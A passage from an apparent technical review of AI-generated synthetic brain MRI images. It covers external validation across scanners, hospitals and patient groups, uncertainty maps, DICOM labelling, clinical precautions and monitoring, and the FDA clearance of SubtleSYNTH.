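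With 3,000 patients, MAGNET could gather several hundred cases of the more common diseases, enough to put a useful limit on the miss rate for each. It is a single-group observational study that uses the full-dose image as its reference standard, so it can count the lesions a synthetic image would have missed but cannot measure what happens to patients whose doctors had only the synthetic image.

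## Scanners, hospitals and diseases the model was not trained on

Even a trial as large as MAGNET can only measure how its networks perform on the scanners and patients of the participating hospitals. To find out whether a result carries over to other hospitals, researchers use external validation, testing the finished model on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. This test is important for synthetic images because a generator can turn an unfamiliar input into an image that looks normal.

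The model's own probabilities may not reveal unreliable output either. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their study, reports the network's uncertainty on each of 1,109 test examinations. None crossed the study's threshold for high uncertainty, although the network's outline of the enhancing tissue was unreliable in 260.

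### What changes from one hospital to the next

| Difference | How it can alter a synthetic image |
|---|---|
| Field strength | T1 is longer at 3 tesla than at 1.5, so the same settings give a different contrast between grey and white matter, which the network may misread as a tissue change |
| Vendor | Built-in filters can smooth a small lesion out of the input or sharpen noise until it resembles one |
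| Sequence settings | A lesion looks fainter or brighter than it would have in the training images, and the network draws a milder or more severe one |
| Preprocessing | Software that removes the skull from the image can cut away part of a tumour at the brain's surface |
| Patient age | An infant's white matter is still bright on T2, as swollen tissue is in an adult |
| Surgery and treatment | Blood left after an operation can be bright on T1 before any injection and pass for enhancement |
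| Disease mix | The network replaces an unfamiliar disease with normal tissue or with a disease that was common in training |

Sequence settings vary more than the names of the sequences suggest. Dar and colleagues had T2 images recorded 80 milliseconds after the pulse, while the volunteers in a study by Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐parametric MRI synthesis for glioblastoma from quantitative MR fingerprinting*, had theirs recorded after 117. Suppose that normal white matter has a T2 of 70 milliseconds and a lesion one of 100. By the signal formula, and ignoring other differences between the tissues, the lesion is brighter than white matter by a factor of

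$$e^{80/70-80/100} = 1.41 \qquad\text{or}\qquad e^{117/70-117/100} = 1.65$$

A network trained only on the later recordings would map a factor of 1.41 to a lesion with a T2 of 88 milliseconds, so its synthetic image would show a milder abnormality than the patient has.

Slice thickness also varies. The test data for *UNISELF*, a program that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions, include 93 people scanned on nine scanners. Nearly all had T1 images with voxels about 1 mm wide. Only 16 had T2 images with voxels of that size, while 72 had T2 slices averaging 3.2 mm thick and five had no T2 image. A lesion 3 mm thick fills at most 60% of a 5 mm slice, so it loses at least 40% of its contrast before the network receives the image.

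Before a network can use an image, software has to rescale its brightness. One common method divides every voxel by the highest value in the image. If a single bright blood vessel raises that value by 25%, all other tissue becomes 20% darker. A hospital that uses a different method from the developer's can therefore change the network's input, even with an identical scanner.

Treatment can change how the input images relate to the image being synthesized, and better rescaling can't correct for that. Bevacizumab, a drug for glioblastoma, makes blood vessels less leaky, so a tumour can stop enhancing while it continues to grow. A network trained on untreated patients may still add the enhancement that usually appears in similar-looking tissue.

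### How few hospitals the evidence comes from

*Deep learning for synthetic contrast-enhanced CT and MRI* (Jo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review in European Radiology, covers 56 studies, 31 on MRI and 25 on CT. The brain was the most frequent target. Dataset sizes ranged from 10 to 7,306, with a median of 218, and 57% of the studies used data from a single centre. In a dataset of median size, a disease that affects 2% of patients contributes about four cases, which researchers have to divide between training and testing.

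Of the studies, 88% reported image similarity scores and 54% reported radiologists' ratings of image quality, but only 30% tested diagnostic performance. The studies that did reported sensitivities of 72% to 92% and specificities of 59% to 95%. These ranges combine different organs, diseases and types of scan, so they are not a reliable forecast for any one hospital's patients. Jo and colleagues conclude that the evidence that synthetic and acquired images are interchangeable for diagnosis is still limited.

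Software that analyses acquired brain scans has the same gap. Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, found external validation in 18.8% of 213 studies. None reported how far performance fell with more noise, lower resolution or data from another source. A second review, *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*, reports that scores fell by 2.5 to 15 percentage points when researchers tested models on another dataset. Models trained on North American and European patients lost 3% to 5% of their Dice score on patients from sub-Saharan Africa, and models trained on gliomas did poorly on meningiomas and metastases.

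### The same model in two clinics

A model's sensitivity can differ between hospitals even if it performs equally well on each kind of lesion. In the Gustave Roussy test of quarter-dose contrast, readers found about 83% of lesions over 10 mm, 46% of those between 5 and 10 mm, and 8% of smaller ones. Overall sensitivity is the average of these figures weighted by how common each size is, so it would be lower at a hospital where more of the lesions are small.

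Suppose that one clinic mostly follows patients with large tumours, and that 80% of its lesions are large, 15% medium and 5% small. Another looks for early metastases, and its lesions split 20%, 35% and 45%. Their sensitivities are

$$0.80\times0.83 + 0.15\times0.46 + 0.05\times0.08 = 0.74$$

$$0.20\times0.83 + 0.35\times0.46 + 0.45\times0.08 = 0.36$$

Of every 100 lesions, the first clinic misses 26 and the second misses 64. If the second clinic relied on the first clinic's published result, it would miss more than twice as many lesions as it expected. The 8% figure is uncertain, but any value between 3% and 13% leaves the second clinic's sensitivity between 34% and 39%.

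A hospital can do this calculation for its own patients if the developer publishes sensitivity by lesion size. The result is an estimate because it assumes that lesions of the same size are equally hard to find everywhere. Sensitivity would be lower than estimated at a clinic whose small lesions are also fainter.

The false-positive rate also depends on the mix of patients. In a conference talk, Thomas (2026) described a network that predicted enhancement from quantitative maps, trained on 46 datasets and tested on 16 cases. It correctly recognised cases without a tumour but gave false positives in tumours that do not enhance. Testing mostly on healthy people would therefore overestimate specificity for a clinic that sees many low-grade gliomas.

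The reliability of a negative prediction also depends on how common enhancing tumours are. Only about half of the negative predictions were correct in Ruffle and colleagues' test set, but they calculate that about 95% would be correct if 30% of patients had enhancing tumours.

### Moving brain models to new scanners

Ni and colleagues trained synthesis networks on scans of healthy volunteers from a Siemens scanner at one centre, then tested them on scans of glioblastoma patients from a GE scanner at another. Both scanners had a field strength of 3 tesla.

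One set of networks received conventional MR images as input, and the other received maps of T1 and T2 from MR fingerprinting. This type of scan varies its settings continuously, and software matches each voxel's signal to a library of simulated signals. The maps are in physical units, so they should depend less on the scanner than the brightness of conventional images does.

With conventional input, the synthetic images had the wrong contrast and poorly defined tumour boundaries, and parts of the FLAIR images lost signal. With the maps, the synthetic FLAIR images closely resembled the acquired ones and showed the tumour boundaries reasonably well. The maps gave better results with every network design and on every image score. But the study included only 32 volunteers and 18 patient scans. The scanner, the hospital and the disease also all changed at once, so the study cannot show which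 of them caused the errors. Ni and colleagues obtained the best published scores, with an SSIM of about 0.93, after adjusting their network on nine of the patient scans, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it would work at a hospital that provides no training data.

*Brain tumor enhancement prediction from pre-contrast conventional weighted images* computes the maps from ordinary images, aiming for some of the same stability without a special scan. Its network was trained on 15 glioma patients who had already had surgery and were scanned on a single GE machine. For patients held out from this group, the method marked a median of 93% of the enhancing tissue and correctly left 96% of the other tissue unmarked. For 493 patients with newly diagnosed glioblastoma, scanned on a Siemens machine, the figures were 81% and 91%, so the share of enhancing tissue it missed almost tripled, from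 7% to 19%. The paper describes the two sets of results as comparable, and they are encouraging for a model trained on 15 people, but that loss is too large for patients with a small area of enhancement.

Training on several hospitals' data is the obvious remedy, but *Towards Personalized Multi-Modal MRI Synthesis across Heterogeneous Datasets* explains that a network trained on a mixture converges on an average appearance that suits none of the hospitals perfectly. The proposed network also receives a label for the dataset each scan came from. On four collections covering glioma, stroke and immune-related brain disease, it scored better than networks trained on one collection. Without the label, the brightness of white matter and the ventricles shifted. However, the training and test data came from the same four collections, and a new hospital has no label until it contributes scans of its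 own.

Even so, variety in the training data seems to help. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of tests of diagnostic software on CT and MRI, identifies exposure to varied data as the key factor. In one of the studies it covers, adding GAN-generated lesions to the training images raised the AUC at outside hospitals from 0.836 to 0.933.

### Children and other tumour types

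In *Exploring the Limitations of Virtual Contrast Prediction in Brain Tumor Imaging*, Caragliano, Macula and colleagues (2025) tested a virtual contrast network on tumour types and patient groups outside its training. The network had produced promising results for one tumour type at one stage of the disease in one dataset, but in the new tests they met "unexpected challenges and limitations". Anna Macula's doctoral thesis, *AI in Medical Imaging* (2026), concludes that contrast agents are "currently irreplaceable".

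Takita, Tatekawa and colleagues report a more favourable result in *AI-based Synthetic Contrast-enhanced MR Images from Noncontrast MR Images*. They used data from several centres and included tumours other than gliomas. SSIM and PSNR were high across tumour types, and the volume of enhancing tumour on the synthetic images correlated significantly with the volume on acquired images. Large tumours can produce such a correlation even when small ones are missing from the synthetic images, so it does not show whether the images would be safe for finding metastases.

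Image quality can differ between diseases even when a model is trained on many cases of each. Eidex and colleagues trained and tested one network on 1,480 glioma, 1,141 meningioma and 1,475 metastasis cases. The whole-brain error was about twice as large for metastases as for the other two. Two clinicians rated images from five patients with each disease on a five-point scale, where 3 meant adequate for routine diagnosis. Gliomas averaged 3.8, meningiomas 3.2 and metastases 2.6. Eidex and colleagues suspect that the acquired metastasis images were of lower quality. But in a box around the tumour, the error was larger for gliomas than for metastases, so a developer who reported only one of these errors could make either disease look safer.

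Children are rare in the training data and differ from adults. Ruffle and colleagues had 352 examinations of children among 11,089. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83% overall but 74% for children's tumours before surgery, with a confidence interval from 56% to 90%. It was also lower, at 79%, for patients from their own London hospital, whose scans go back to 2006. Accuracy would probably be lower at a hospital new to the network, because the researchers picked the test patients at random from the same ten collections as the training patients.

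Contrast boosting has generalised better. In *Deep learning for contrast-enhanced MRI in pediatric brain imaging*, Macula, Morana and colleagues (2026) tested a network on 22 children with brain tumours after it had been trained on about 2,000 adult examinations to boost full-dose images. In the 19 children whose tumours enhanced, the contrast-to-noise ratio between tumour and normal tissue rose by 187% on average. In the ten aged two or under it rose by 154%, even though white matter changes rapidly at that age. A tumour that was already bright before the injection gained no false enhancement.

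Macula and colleagues, several of whom work for Bracco, which sells contrast agents, attribute this to the design, which amplifies only what the injection has changed. They had no double-dose scans to compare with the result, and they had selected children whose images were free of motion. *Deep Learning-Based Signal Amplification of T1-Weighted Single-Dose Images Improves Metastasis Detection* also used scans acquired outside the developers' centre, and readers found more lesions on the boosted full-dose images of patients with metastases. Neither result supports virtual contrast without an injection, for which the network has to predict the change itself.

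### What an external validation should include

Developers should finalise the network, preprocessing and any cutoffs before the test begins, and should not adjust them using scans from the test hospitals. The Society of Radiographers' *AI could reduce need for contrast injections in heart MRI scans* (2026) describes an Oxford study that could serve as a template. It tested virtual contrast for the heart prospectively at several centres, with blinded assessment. A brain study should compare readers' diagnoses patient by patient.

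The test hospitals should cover every scanner vendor and field strength the product will be used with, and include general hospitals as well as tumour centres. The test data should include scans of each important disease from more than one type of scanner, and scans of more than one disease from each scanner. Otherwise researchers cannot tell whether a problem is due to the scanner or the disease. Scanning the same volunteers on two machines would isolate the effect of the scanner, though only for healthy tissue.

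The number of hospitals tested matters as well as the number of patients. If the model works at all $n$ hospitals in a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it fails is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. That is 45% for five hospitals, 26% for ten and 14% for 20. Studies should report results separately for each hospital and give the worst one as much attention as the average.

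| Subgroup | Minimum evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions under 5 mm, 5 to 10 mm and over 10 mm | Sensitivity for each size, with at least 59 patients per size | Do not use the image to search for lesions of that size |
| Children, with those under two counted separately | Readers' results in each age group | Acquire the sequence |
| Patients after surgery, radiotherapy or drugs that affect blood vessels | Separate results for each treatment | Limit use to untreated patients |
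| Tumours that do not enhance, and people without a tumour | False findings per 100 patients in each group | Do not use the image to rule enhancement in or out |
| Rare diseases that would change treatment | Cases pooled from many hospitals' archives | Do not use the image when a doctor suspects the disease |
| Other scanners, sequence settings or slice thicknesses | Tests across the full range allowed | Have the software reject the scan |

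If readers miss none of the 59 cases, the true miss rate is probably below 5%. Even this modest standard is hard to reach for rare diseases. If a disease appears in one of every 500 examinations, researchers would need about 29,500 consecutive examinations to find 59 cases, so they would have to search archives. Several lesions in one patient should not count as separate cases, because the same scanner fault or patient movement may affect them all.

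Software can enforce some of these limits by reading the patient's age, the scanner model, the field strength and the slice thickness from the image file. It cannot reject a patient for having a disease that nobody has diagnosed yet. For a first diagnosis, the hospital should therefore acquire the sequence unless the validation covered the full range of diseases that such patients turn out to have. Follow-up of a known, untreated meningioma is a much narrower use, and a developer could realistically collect enough cases to test it.

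## Precautions when synthetic images are read in the clinic

Some synthetic images will be wrong even in a narrow use, such as the follow-up of a known meningioma, and in routine practice there is no reference image to check them against. A department has to limit the harm by choosing suitable patients, checking the input, managing how radiologists read the synthetic images, and occasionally comparing them with real scans.

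### Which patients and which questions

Synthetic images are safest when the radiologist already knows roughly what they should show. For example, a patient with a known 3 cm meningioma has earlier acquired scans that show its position, shape and enhancement, so a radiologist would notice if the tumour were missing from the synthetic image. In a first search for metastases, the radiologist has no known lesions to check the image against, so a missing one could go unnoticed.

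Lesion size widens the gap. Suppose that 30% of a group of patients have one lesion, that the synthetic images show no false ones, and that readers miss as many lesions as in the Gustave Roussy test, about 17% of those over 10 mm and 92% of those of 5 mm or less. After a normal synthetic image, the chance that a patient has a lesion after all is

$$\frac{0.30\times0.17}{0.30\times0.17+0.70}=7\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{0.30\times0.92}{0.30\times0.92+0.70}=28\%$$

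for large and small lesions respectively. A normal image is good evidence against a large lesion and almost no evidence against a small one. A patient with a known meningioma can also develop a small new lesion elsewhere, so the report should state which question the synthetic image was meant to answer.

A network with a given error rate is much safer when used to add contrast injections than to omit them. If a hospital uses the network of Ruffle and colleagues only to add contrast to examinations planned without it, patients whose tumours it flags avoid a second visit, and patients whose tumours it misses get the examination they would have had anyway. Ruffle and colleagues also suggest that patients with a negative prediction might, with caution, go without gadolinium, but a miss would then take away information the patient would otherwise have had.

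### Rejecting unsuitable inputs

Software can refuse scans from untested scanners or age groups, and it can also check the input images for missing slices, head movement and poor alignment between sequences. In the breast study *Influence of dominant sequence artifacts on generative AI for virtual contrast-enhancement*, researchers graded the diffusion slices for artefacts, and readers separately judged the virtual images generated from the worst-graded slices. A hospital could set a cutoff grade beyond which the network does not run.

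Software can prevent simple mix-ups by checking its input images. A network for virtual contrast needs a T1 image acquired before any contrast injection. DICOM, the standard format for medical image files, has codes that distinguish these images from those acquired during or after injection, and the software should stop if the code is wrong or absent. It should also reject images that another network generated, since their errors would pass into the new image.

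Checking brightness alone is not enough to show that a synthesis model will work on a new hospital's scans. The breast imaging paper *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* describes a test on 192 patients from a Swedish hospital that supplied no training data. The overall brightness of the hospital's contrast-enhanced images closely matched that of the developers' own data, but the fine detail differed, and enhancement peaked after about 280 seconds instead of 450. A program that outlined tumours on the synthetic images had a Dice score of 0.46, against 0.60 on the developers' data. Part of this drop came from the outlining program, whose score on acquired images also fell, from 0.63 to 0.51.

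### Marking the image as synthetic

A DICOM file contains an image and fields describing the patient, the scanner and the settings. Several of these fields can indicate that an image is synthetic, but no single field is conclusive.

| Field | What it records | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Image Type | Whether an image is original (for MR, reconstructed directly from k-space) or derived from other images | Ordinary subtraction images are also derived |
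| Synthetic Data | Whether some or all of the content is artificial | Optional |
| Contributing Equipment | The software that made the image | Optional, with two codes that could apply |
| Derivation Description and Code | How the image was made, in words or as a code | Optional, with no standard code for synthesis by a neural network |
| Source Image Sequence | The images from which the software computed this one | Optional |

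DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2024) defines original and derived images. DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) introduced the newer Synthetic Data field in March 2024, with the values YES and NO, for content "made artificially rather than being a faithful representation of acquired data". A synthetic FLAIR image fits this wording, but the stated reason for the change was to label data for machine learning, system testing and other non-clinical purposes, so a vendor might argue that the field does not apply to images meant for a patient's care. Innolitics, a software company that publishes a searchable copy of the standard, lists the field as optional, so its absence does not show that an image is real.

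The other fields are also open to interpretation. Software that creates artificial data counts as "synthesizing equipment", while software that applies an AI model counts as "processing equipment", so a sequence-conversion network fits both definitions. The list of derivation codes in DICOM's *Content Mapping Resource* (2026), last revised in June 2026, includes smoothing, subtraction and many other operations but not generating a missing sequence. Vendors may add their own codes, which other companies' software may not recognise. The standard also allows a synthetic file to carry the model name of the scanner it imitates.

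Hospitals should therefore specify in the purchase contract how the vendor fills in each DICOM field, in addition to any labelling the law requires. The images also need a visible label, because a radiologist may never open the file's header. The word "synthetic" should appear in the name of the image series and on every slice, outside the brain so that it doesn't interfere with measurements. Text in the picture stays there when someone copies a slice into a presentation for a tumour conference, but the DICOM fields are lost.

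### Reading the source images first

The radiologist should see the synthetic image next to the acquired images that the software used. If the vendor fills in the Source Image Sequence field, the viewing program can find and open the acquired images automatically. Any real information about the patient in the synthetic image comes from the acquired images, so a finding visible on them needs little support from the synthetic image.

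A finding that appears only on the synthetic image may be a hallucination, or the network may have picked up something real in the input scans that a person cannot see. The radiologist can't tell which by looking longer and should ask for the acquired sequence.

The order of reading matters because a convincing image can influence how a radiologist sees the others. Granstedt and colleagues cite experiments in which people, including clinicians, adopted errors and biases from AI systems. They also warn that a network's output can make an examination seem more informative than the measurements justify. A radiologist who records an impression of the source images before opening the synthetic one has an independent reading to compare it with. This takes extra time, and if radiologists distrust the software so much that they recheck everything, the hospital loses most of the benefit.

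### How uncertainty maps work

Some software supplies an uncertainty map, which highlights the areas where its output is unstable. The software generates several images $z_1,\dots,z_K$ from the same input and calculates their average and spread at each voxel:

$$\bar z=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k, \qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(z_k-\bar z)^2}$$

The map displays $s$ or $s^2$. The images differ because the software changes something between runs. A diffusion model can start from different noise each time. A GAN can use dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's connections in each run. Developers can also separately train several networks, called an ensemble, and compare their outputs.

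*Conditional Generative Models for Contrast-Enhanced Synthesis of T1w and T1 Maps* (2024) generates repeated samples of virtual contrast-enhanced brain images, using their average as the predicted image and their spread as the uncertainty map. With flow matching, a method related to diffusion, the average showed blurred enhancement, but the map clearly marked the tumour area as uncertain.

Repeated sampling can estimate the probability that a lesion is present, which a single image does not show. In the group of 100 patients with indistinguishable inputs, 30 of whom have an enhancing lesion, a well-trained diffusion model draws the lesion in about 30% of its outputs. The average at that spot is 0.3 and the spread is 0.46, which should prompt a contrast injection. If a lesion has a 10% probability, ten runs will all omit it in 35% of patients ($0.9^{10}$), and the map will show nothing. With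 100 runs, this would almost never happen.

The spread of an ensemble's outputs measures only how much they differ from one another, not how far they are from the truth. For example, if 100 patients have input scans that look the same, but 30 of them have a lesion the inputs don't show, ten networks trained with absolute error would all show normal tissue in all 100 patients. The uncertainty map would be blank, although 30 lesions are missing. An ensemble trained on scans without a certain disease can fail in the same way, since all its members have the same gap in their training.

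A model's design also affects how much its images vary between runs. The breast method in *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* starts from the patient's unenhanced image plus a little noise, so the anatomy stays the same in every run and only the contrast varies slightly. An older diffusion model, which starts from pure noise, drew the same tumour with a different extent each time. The newer method's images are easier to use, but because their stability comes partly from the design, it is not evidence that the tumour outline is correct.

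### Four radiologists and 40 breast scans

The same work, from July 2026, includes a test of how synthetic images and uncertainty maps affect decisions. Four radiologists with 5 to 15 years of experience each compared synthetic contrast-enhanced images with the acquired ones in 40 breast MRI cases and judged what would have happened if they had relied on the synthetic images.

| Effect on the patient's management | Share of assessments |
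|---|---|
| Major change | 30.0% |
| Minor difference, same management | 34.4% |
| No change | 35.6% |

The paper emphasises that management would have stayed the same in 70% of assessments, but a major change in the other 30% is far too many for an image meant to replace a scan. The test also could not measure how often the method shows a tumour in a healthy woman, because the cases came from a collection of patients with breast cancer.

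The radiologists also saw an uncertainty map made from ten runs. With the synthetic images and the map, they said they would avoid or defer the contrast injection in 64% of cases. The map raised their confidence in 32% of assessments and lowered it in 17%. When it lowered their confidence, they asked for the injection 88% of the time. In complex cases, the map lowered confidence in 41% of assessments and raised it in 14%.

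These percentages don't show how many of the major changes in management fell among the cases in which a radiologist would have skipped the injection. That overlap would be 19% of assessments if the two were unrelated, and zero if the map had worked perfectly.

There are signs that the confidence map did not work perfectly. Radiologists reported cases in which it indicated high confidence although the image was clinically wrong. In one case, the assessments of the real and synthetic images were identical even though the synthetic tumour was in the wrong place. The four radiologists hardly agreed on how the map affected their confidence (kappa between 0.02 and 0.10).

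This evidence is about the breast. The closest brain study is *Uncertainty-Aware and Lesion-Specific Image Synthesis in Multiple Sclerosis Magnetic Resonance Imaging* by Finck, Li and colleagues (2022). They trained a GAN on 50 patients to generate double inversion recovery (DIR) images from T1 and FLAIR images. DIR suppresses the signal from both fluid and normal white matter. Two neuroradiologists then counted lesions in 60 scans of 50 other patients from three centres, without knowing which images were synthetic.

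| Average number of lesions per scan | FLAIR | Synthetic DIR | Acquired DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1, lesions typical of multiple sclerosis | 22.5 | 26.7 | 28.6 |
| Reader 2, lesions typical of multiple sclerosis | 19.9 | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| Reader 1, lesions in or next to the cortex | 8.7 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Both readers counted more lesions on the synthetic images than on FLAIR. Reader 1 counted significantly fewer on the synthetic images than on acquired DIR, and the shortfall was largest near the cortex, where DIR is most useful. The averages do not show whether the readers counted the same lesions on the synthetic images and on acquired DIR.

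Finck and colleagues made their uncertainty maps by applying dropout to one of the last layers of the network and running it 100 times per patient. In their examples, false bright spots stood out on the map, while true lesions varied little between runs. But the readers did not use the maps when they counted lesions, so the study doesn't show that the maps improve diagnosis. An error from an earlier layer could also appear in all 100 images and show low uncertainty on the map.

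### When to acquire the real scan

The breast study suggests which synthetic images deserve suspicion. The odds of a larger effect on management were 3.6 times as high for each standard deviation by which an image looked more artificial, and 2.1 times as high for each standard deviation of case complexity. They fell by almost half for each standard deviation of reader experience. Ratings of image quality made no difference once the other factors were taken into account. A department could combine these findings with the earlier precautions and acquire the missing sequence if any of the following applies:

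- The software rejects the input, or the radiologist sees an artefact in it.
- A finding appears only on the synthetic image, or the synthetic image lacks one that the sources show.
- The uncertainty map highlights the area on which the decision depends.
- The result would start, stop or change a treatment.
- The images do not explain the patient's symptoms.
- The case is complex, or the image looks artificial.

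A blank uncertainty map should not override any of the other conditions, because the map can miss errors. Someone also has to apply the rules while the patient is still in the scanner. In Finck and colleagues' protocol, the DIR sequence took 6 minutes 31 seconds. If 30% of patients need it, the average time saved per patient falls from 6.5 minutes to 4.6. If the radiologist notices the problem only after the patient has gone home, the patient has to come back. Timing is easier with virtual contrast because staff can give the injection at the end of the examination.

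### Errors in later scans, treatment plans and archives

A false lesion on a synthetic image can hide a new one at the next scan, and a lesion missing from a synthetic image can look new on a later acquired scan. Reader 1 in the multiple sclerosis study counted on average 1.9 fewer lesions on synthetic than on acquired DIR. If a patient has a synthetic image this year and an acquired one next year, that difference could look like about two new lesions, and the neurologist might switch to a stronger drug although the disease has not changed. Doctors should compare synthetic images with acquired ones only when they can check the difference on a sequence that the scanner ran both times.

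If a doctor outlines a tumour for radiotherapy on a virtual contrast image, the outline is saved as a separate file that others may use without seeing the image. Under the DICOM rule, content derived from an image whose Synthetic Data field is YES should also be marked YES, and radiotherapy plan files include this field. A sentence such as "no enhancement" in a written report has no such field, so the radiologist has to state that the finding comes from a synthetic image.

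Synthetic images also accumulate in hospital archives, which developers use to train new software. Suppose 40% of the archived images of a sequence are synthetic, and the network that generated them always shows the more likely finding. If 60% of patients with a certain input have a lesion, all the synthetic images for that input will show one, and so will 76% of the archived images for it. If 45% have a lesion, none of the synthetic images will show one, and only 27% of the archived images will. A new network trained on this archive would overestimate how often common findings occur and underestimate how often uncommon ones do.

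He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested an extreme case of such contamination on chest X-rays. They trained image generators in four rounds, using only the previous round's output in each round after the first. The statistical distance between the generated and real images rose from 22.9 to 115.9, signs of pneumonia became rarer, and the share of images that looked male grew from 53% to 70%. Diagnostic programs trained on 5,000 synthetic X-rays also did worse on real X-rays than programs trained on 5,000 real ones, with an AUC 0.13 lower for lung lesions.

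The decline should be slower in brain archives, because they will still contain many acquired images and a synthetic FLAIR image is made from the patient's own scans. In He and colleagues' experiments, mixing in real images reduced the damage and filtering out poor synthetic images helped further, but adding more synthetic images did not help. Both remedies are easier if the archive records which images are synthetic. If the Synthetic Data field is empty, developers should treat the image's origin as unknown.

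### Checking a sample of patients against the real scan

Precautions at the time of reading catch only the errors that someone suspects. To find errors that look convincing, a department has to keep acquiring the real sequence in some patients, chosen at random before anyone sees the synthetic image. Suppose 20 of 1,000 synthetic images are wrong and five of them look odd. If radiologists acquire the real sequence only when they have doubts, they will find at most those five and may conclude that they catch every error.

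Acquiring the real sequence in a sample of patients takes little scanner time when the sequence needs no contrast. The FLAIR sequence in Finck and colleagues' training data took just under four minutes. A hospital that uses 2,000 synthetic FLAIR images a year and acquires the real one in 5% of patients would spend about six and a half hours of scanner time on this annually. In these patients, one radiologist should report on the synthetic image before a second compares it with the acquired one, and the final report should rely on the acquired image.

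A sample of 100 patients is too small to measure rare misses, since perhaps ten of them have the disease in question. It is more useful for detecting faults that affect many patients, such as those that follow a scanner upgrade. If an upgrade spoils one synthetic image in five, acquiring the real sequence in the next 14 patients gives a 96% chance of finding at least one spoiled image. Departments should therefore schedule extra comparisons of synthetic and acquired images after every change of scanner, settings or software.

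Measurements can reveal a drift sooner than counts of missed lesions. Finck and colleagues measured the ratio of lesion brightness to that of normal white matter. At one outside centre this ratio was 11% higher on synthetic than on acquired images, and at the other it was 21% lower. A hospital could track the same ratio in its own sample and stop using the software if the gap between synthetic and acquired images exceeds a limit set in advance.

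Monitoring virtual contrast is harder because the comparison requires the injection that virtual contrast is meant to avoid. Patients with severe kidney disease can't be included in a random sample, so the results will come from people who have less to gain from virtual contrast. For patients outside the sample, whenever a later scan with a real injection shows a lesion, the hospital can check whether it should already have been visible on the virtual image. The hospital should also record how often each radiologist asks for a real scan. A rate that falls towards zero could mean that the images are good or that the radiologist has stopped questioning them, and the random sample helps to tell which.

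## Regulation of synthetic images as medical devices

Hospitals normally buy software that its manufacturer already has permission to sell. Before any radiologist starts checking images, the evidence has been judged by the FDA in the United States or, for most diagnostic software in the European Union, by an independent inspection body. The permission covers a particular use, such as one part of the body or one dose of contrast agent, which may be narrower than the use a hospital has in mind.

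### The American route and SubtleSYNTH

US law counts software that processes medical images as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some programs that advise doctors, but only if they do not process or analyse images. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class II devices need 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo procedure instead. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly.

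Subtle Medical sought 510(k) clearance for SubtleSYNTH, its network that generates STIR images of the spine. The FDA received the application on 10 May 2024 and cleared the product 62 days later, on 11 July. It placed SubtleSYNTH in class II under 21 CFR 892.2050, which covers systems for managing and processing medical images, including programs that only display scans. Innolitics' *AiMIFY (1.x)*, a copy of the FDA's record for another product in this category, lists the regulation's special controls, the extra requirements for class II devices. These are voluntary standards for image files, image compression and display test patterns. None of them covers invented or missing lesions, so the evidence on those depends on what the manufacturer submits and what the FDA's reviewers ask for.

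The predicate was an earlier version of SyMRI, the physics-based program for the brain. In its summary for the FDA, Subtle Medical argued that its product and SyMRI both generate MR contrasts from scanner data. It said that neither imaging the spine instead of the brain nor producing fewer contrasts changed the intended use.

Besides the two reader studies of 104 cases, the company ran a technical test on 80 examinations. Staff marked small regions of bone, disc, fluid, spinal cord and fat on the acquired and synthetic STIR images, compared their brightness, and found no significant bias in any of the five tissues. Because every patient has these tissues, the test checks whether the network reproduces ordinary anatomy, but not whether it leaves out or adds lesions.

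The test cases in the reader studies were somewhat more varied than the training data. The 424 training cases came from GE, Hitachi, Philips and Siemens scanners and from patients aged 14 to 89. The test cases also included Toshiba scanners, six examinations at the very low field strength of 0.3 tesla, and patients as young as one year. The summary gives no separate results for young children or for 0.3 tesla, and the clearance sets no age limit. The company did not know the patients' ethnicity because the data were anonymous, and it suggested inferring it from census figures for the places the scans came from.

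### Is a neural network equivalent to a formula?

Under US law, a new device that uses different technology from its predicate can be cleared only if the evidence shows that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and the differences do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. In its summary, Subtle Medical acknowledges that SubtleSYNTH and SyMRI use different algorithms and states that the differences "do not raise different questions of safety or efficacy". The FDA had to accept the company's claim to clear the product, but its letter gives no reasons for the decision.

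There is a good argument that SubtleSYNTH raises different safety questions from its predicate, SyMRI. FDA guidance from 2014 describes a different question as one that the new device's technology raises, that did not apply to the predicate, and that poses a significant concern. The main safety questions for SubtleSYNTH are what it does when a patient has a disease that was missing from its training scans, and whether it draws lesions more often if it was trained on scans from a tumour centre. Neither question applies to SyMRI, which uses a formula.

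The question that matters to a patient is still the same for both products, namely whether a radiologist reaches the same diagnosis as with the acquired image. Reader studies answer this whatever the cause of the errors. Varian, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, used similar reasoning in the summary that the FDA (2026) published for a program that computes CT images from MRI. Varian had replaced one neural network with another and argued that questions about the software's performance had applied to the old version too.

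This reply is more convincing for a formula than for a network. A fault in a formula tends to affect nearly everyone, as the thin bright rim on all the computed images in the Lucerne study did, so a small study will reveal it. A network's errors depend on the individual patient and may be rare, so a study of the same 104 cases is more likely to miss them. Accepting SyMRI as a predicate is defensible, but a learned generator should need a larger study than a physics-based one to be trusted equally, and the category's special controls do not require one.

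SubtleSYNTH can now serve as a predicate itself. A company whose network generates brain images could argue, as Subtle Medical did, that imaging a different part of the body does not change the intended use, but it would still need its own evidence on brain disease.

### What has clearance for the brain

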